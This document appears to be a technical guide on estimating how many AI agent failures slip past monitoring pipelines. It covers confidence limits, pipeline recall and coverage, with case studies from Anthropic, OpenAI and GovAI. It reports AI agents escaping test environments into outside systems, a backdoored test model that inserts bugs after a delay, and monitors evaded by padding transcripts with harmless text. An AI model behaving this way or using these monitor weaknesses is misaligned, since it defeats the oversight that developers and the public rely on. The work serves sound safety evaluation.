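Another monitor, based on the SAFE method, reads the control model's internal signals. The researchers set its threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the rate on held-out data averaged 26.5% over three training runs. That average is uncertain because each run's held-out data covered only three basic tasks, but the threshold clearly didn't work as intended on new tasks. With weakened robots that failed more often, acting on this monitor's alarms reduced costs in three of six evaluations.

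The monitors looked much better on ordinary measures. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, five measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. But no combination showed clearly lower losses from acting on alarms than from never intervening.

Part of the difference came from the length of the attempts. Every failed attempt ran to the time limit, so a score that just counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers scored the progress monitor only on the early part of each attempt, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

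### From boundary scores to rates in use

Boundary tests find weaknesses, but to estimate recall in use, the tester has to weight their results by how common borderline and blatant failures are in operation, as with recall by failure type. Bayesian safety validation includes these frequencies in its estimate through p(x). With paired cases, the tester has to get them from real failures or from importance weights.

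Labels are also least certain near the boundary, so a reviewer should re-read the pairs that a good monitor gets wrong before counting them as the monitor's errors.

False alarm rates need the same correction for frequency. In Zheng and colleagues' test on a busy database, the guard that checks version numbers wrongly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when the share of harmless changes was 10%, and 45.5% when it was 70%.

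## Combining the estimates into a claim about missed failures

A team can multiply its estimates of the failure rate and the miss rate to estimate how many failures the monitor misses. For a safety claim, it should multiply upper limits instead of best estimates, so that the true figure probably doesn't exceed the result.

### Multiplying two upper limits

Take the service with 10 million sessions a week, and suppose its team has an upper limit of 2 in 100,000 on the failure rate and 60% on the miss rate. Then

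10,000,000 × 0.00002 × 0.6 = 120

so at most 120 failures a week go unseen. This is a limit on the weekly average. If the average really were 120, about one week in 20 would have more than 138.

To make the claim at 95% confidence, the team computes each limit at 97.5%. Each limit then has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low. The product can be too low only if at least one limit is, which has at most a 2.5% + 2.5% = 5% chance of happening, even if the two tests share data. Two 95% limits would guarantee only 90% confidence. If a test of n rollouts finds no failures, using 97.5% instead of 95% raises the limit on the failure rate from about 3 ÷ n to about 3.7 ÷ n, so the team needs 23% more rollouts to reach the same limit.

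One test could produce limits on both the failure rate and the miss rate. Suppose judges check 860,000 random sessions and find 9 failures, of which the monitor missed 2. The 97.5% upper limits are then 2 in 100,000 for the failure rate and 60% for the miss rate. The best estimate is 23 missed failures a week, much lower than these limits imply together. When both limits come from the same sessions, multiplying them gives a looser limit than necessary. Two missed failures in 860,000 sessions give a direct 95% limit of 73 a week. Multiplication is useful when the limits come from different tests, such as importance sampling for the failure rate and generated cases for the miss rate.

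A service already in use can also start from the failures that its monitor catches:

unseen failures = caught failures × miss rate ÷ (1 − miss rate)

With 80 caught failures a week and a miss rate of 60%, this also gives 120 missed failures a week, before allowing for chance variation in the 80. But flagged cases give no evidence about the miss rate, and underestimating it can make this result far too low. The first calculation is safer because a failure rate of at most 2 in 100,000 means at most 200 failures a week, even if the evidence on the miss rate is worthless.

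### What the confidence level leaves out

The 95% accounts only for random variation in sampling. It assumes the test measured the right thing, and the table shows how the limit of 120 changes if it didn't.

| Assumption | Example of how it could fail | Limit becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Test sessions match real use | The test left out a group that sends 1% of sessions and has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | 180 |
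| The judge recognises every failure | It overlooks half of them | 240 |
| The test failures resemble real ones | A fifth of real failures are of a kind that the monitor never catches | 136 |
| The system behaves the same when tested | It fails three times as often in real use | 360 |
| Nothing has changed since the test | An update doubles the failure rate | 240 |

The first row assumes that the monitor also misses 60% of the new group's failures. The third row uses the earlier formula for mixing foreseen and unforeseen kinds of failure.

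The confidence level also assumes that the sessions are independent and that the team chose in advance which result to report. If the team calculates five 97.5% upper limits and reports the lowest, the chance that this limit is too low could be as high as 12.5%. If the failure rate comes from importance sampling, the test distribution must also cover every important type of failure, and if it comes from extrapolation, the fitted line must stay straight beyond the observed data.

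### Following a failure through the whole pipeline

A failure that the monitor flags can still go unseen. Many AI companies' monitors work offline, which means they read a record of what an agent did after it has acted. Software then filters the flags, and people review some of what remains. Suppose the system fails 100 times in a week:

| Stage | Share that passes | Failures left | Lost at this stage |
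|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers the session | 95% | 95 | 5 |
| The monitor flags the failure | 80% | 76 | 19 |
| The flag survives later filters | 90% | 68 | 8 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 85% | 58 | 10 |

The pipeline catches 58% of failures, so it misses 42 a week, not the 20 that the monitor's recall alone would suggest. Even if the monitor flagged every failure it checked, the pipeline would catch only 73%. The limit of 120 missed failures also counts only the monitor's misses. If the monitor's recall is at least 40% and the other three shares are exactly right, the pipeline catches at least 29% of failures, and the limit rises to 142.

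Each stage's share must be estimated from the failures that reach that stage. Reviewers, for example, should be tested on failures that the monitor flagged and the filters kept, because those may be easier to recognise than failures in general.

It's better to test all the stages at once by placing known failures in live traffic and counting how many of them reviewers escalate. If reviewers escalate 58 of 100, the team can claim at 95% confidence that the pipeline catches at least 49%. If the team tested each stage separately on 100 cases and multiplied the four lower limits, it could claim only about 37%, despite using four times as many cases.

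*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of test for AI agents that do research inside AI companies. It notes that US airport security already projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. It also warns that results from such tests probably overstate real detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

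Reviewers' capacity also limits how many failures a service can catch. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. The service in the running example also has about 100,000 flags a week, 80 of which are real failures. If its reviewers read only 50 sessions, they could catch at most 50 of the week's 100 failures, however good the monitor and filters were.

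A failure can also reach a reviewer too late. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the harm happens quickly, the team should count a failure as caught only if someone stops it in time.

### Gaps in coverage

Coverage looks like the easiest share to measure, but a high average can hide a serious gap when dangerous activity is concentrated in the unmonitored part, as happened at OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its monitoring. Yet in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running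 on those tests.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar gap. A setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging that would have sent them to review. The filters' recall on that traffic was therefore zero, regardless of their test results. A team should measure coverage separately for each kind of use, especially where the agent has the most freedom to do harm.

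### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 fellowship study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, examines whether outsiders can judge this kind of monitoring. It covers Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two companies GovAI found to have published information about their offline monitoring. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions a misaligned AI might take.

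GovAI concludes that outsiders can't work out how effective Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring is overall. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. For example, if a tenth of misbehaviour is obvious and the monitor catches only that tenth, it will flag every case employees report but have a recall of only 10%.

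GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the share of those that reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks similar to the attacks that a real model might attempt.

The first three figures are enough to calculate the recall of the whole pipeline. In the example above, they would be 95%, 72% and 85%, which again multiply to 58%. Whether that result applies to real attacks depends on the fifth recommendation. None of the five recommendations includes reporting the failure rate, so an outsider would know what share of attacks go unseen but not how many.

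OpenAI's other published figures have the same gap. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding sessions over five months, with about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and no real conversation flagged at the highest severity. If we cautiously assume 10 million sessions, the rate of highest-severity flags is below about 0.3 per million. As with the zero counts in system cards, the upper limit on the rate of the behaviour itself depends on the monitor's recall.

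### Checking the account against Anthropic's report

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview mostly supports GovAI's criticism, but it includes one small test of the later filters. Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and the pipeline's second stage passed on four of them. With only five cases, the true share could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. The test covered only one of two monitors, and Anthropic says it regularly changes the filters without checking how this affects recall.

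There is also evidence that the filters lose real failures. The model twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached reviewers through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks the filters probably dropped them because the filters concentrate on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

The report also shows why no single recall figure describes the monitor. These are Anthropic's results for the version that reads both the conversation and the agent's latest output, and reasons before it decides:

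| Test set | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| 20 hard benchmark cases | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 tokens of harmless text before and after | 32% |
| The best attack strategy that an outside tester found | about 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The 32% figure is less relevant to real use, because the monitor normally checks a long session many times as it grows. Anthropic argues that the model is unlikely to find the best attack strategy without help. That may be right, but the recall figure then depends on a judgement about the model as well as on the test.

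Separately from the claim in this section, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once, so the company's monitoring would probably produce evidence of the problem. If the pipeline has an independent 58% chance of catching each attack, it has an 82% chance of catching at least one of two and a 93% chance of catching at least one of three. But if the attacks all use the same blind spot, repeated attempts don't raise the chance of detection, and catching one attack doesn't undo the harm from the others.

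Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have replied publicly to the GovAI study. The main gap remains in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, where, as Pistillo and colleagues note, the company says it hasn't extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review steps. OpenAI has left reliability standards for its reviewers to future work.

The companies have a reason to withhold some details. Anthropic redacts its description of the known gaps so that future models can't learn about them from public text, and it admits that its protection relies partly on secrecy. This is a fair reason not to publish exactly which deployments have weak coverage, but a single figure for how many synthetic attacks reach reviewers would reveal much less. Independent assessors could check the rest. Charnock and colleagues propose giving them the same access as employees and having them examine coverage, accuracy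 and review, then publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

### What to measure first on a small budget

A small team should start with cheap checks that can expose large errors:

1. Define the failure event, the unit and the expected mix of use. Without these, later results can't be combined.
2. Use the logs to find which sessions never reach the monitor.
3. Put ten known failures through the whole pipeline. If some stage loses half of all failures, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all ten get through.
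4. Judge a few thousand ordinary sessions to get a first limit on the failure rate.
5. Generate failures of each known type, and audit unflagged sessions, starting just below the threshold.
6. Hold out whole types of failure, and test pairs on both sides of the failure boundary.
7. Use importance sampling, splitting or extrapolation if the limit on the failure rate is still too high.

The fourth step won't be enough for a large service. About 3,700 clean sessions give a 97.5% upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which still allows 10,000 failures a week. The rare-event methods come last because they take more skill, and because the team first needs to know the main types of failure to check that its test distribution covers them.

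After that, the team should compare each limit with its best estimate. In the test of 860,000 sessions, the limit on the failure rate is 1.9 times the estimate, and the limit on the miss rate is 2.7 times the estimate. Judging another 860,000 sessions would typically lower the limit on the failure rate only from 2 to about 1.7 in 100,000. If the team instead tested the monitor on 80 realistic failures and it missed 16, the limit on the miss rate would fall from 60% to about 30%. That would halve the claim to about 60 unseen failures a week, and it would cost far less than judging the extra sessions.

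### When to test again

Some changes invalidate only part of the evidence, so the team doesn't always have to repeat everything:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The failure rate, and the miss rate on the new model's own failures |
| New monitor, threshold, filter or review process | The share of saved and fresh failures that get through the pipeline |
| New users, tools or tasks | The mix of use, coverage, the failure rate and the miss rate on any new types |
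| A real incident of an untested type | The miss rate on varied examples of that type, and how often it occurs in past sessions |

New tools could trigger new failures even when the model is the same. In a test of its pre-release audit, Anthropic trained a model to start inserting bugs in code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour. Anthropic notes that its current internal use wouldn't trigger it either, but that a new tool could. Its monitoring did catch the bugs when they appeared.

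Small changes can add up even if no single change seems to justify a new test. Charnock and colleagues warn that findings about monitoring go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their systems. They recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. A low-effort way to do this is to run 25 known failures through the pipeline every week. If the pipeline normally catches 58%, it will catch eight or fewer by chance in only about 1% of weeks, so a result that low is a good reason to investigate.

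An incident at another organization can also justify a new test. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic investigated its own tests. It then built a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen and ran monitors over transcripts of its recent tests to look for earlier escapes, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Searching old records has the same coverage problem as monitoring. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. When Anthropic scanned those in August, it found a fourth incident from January.
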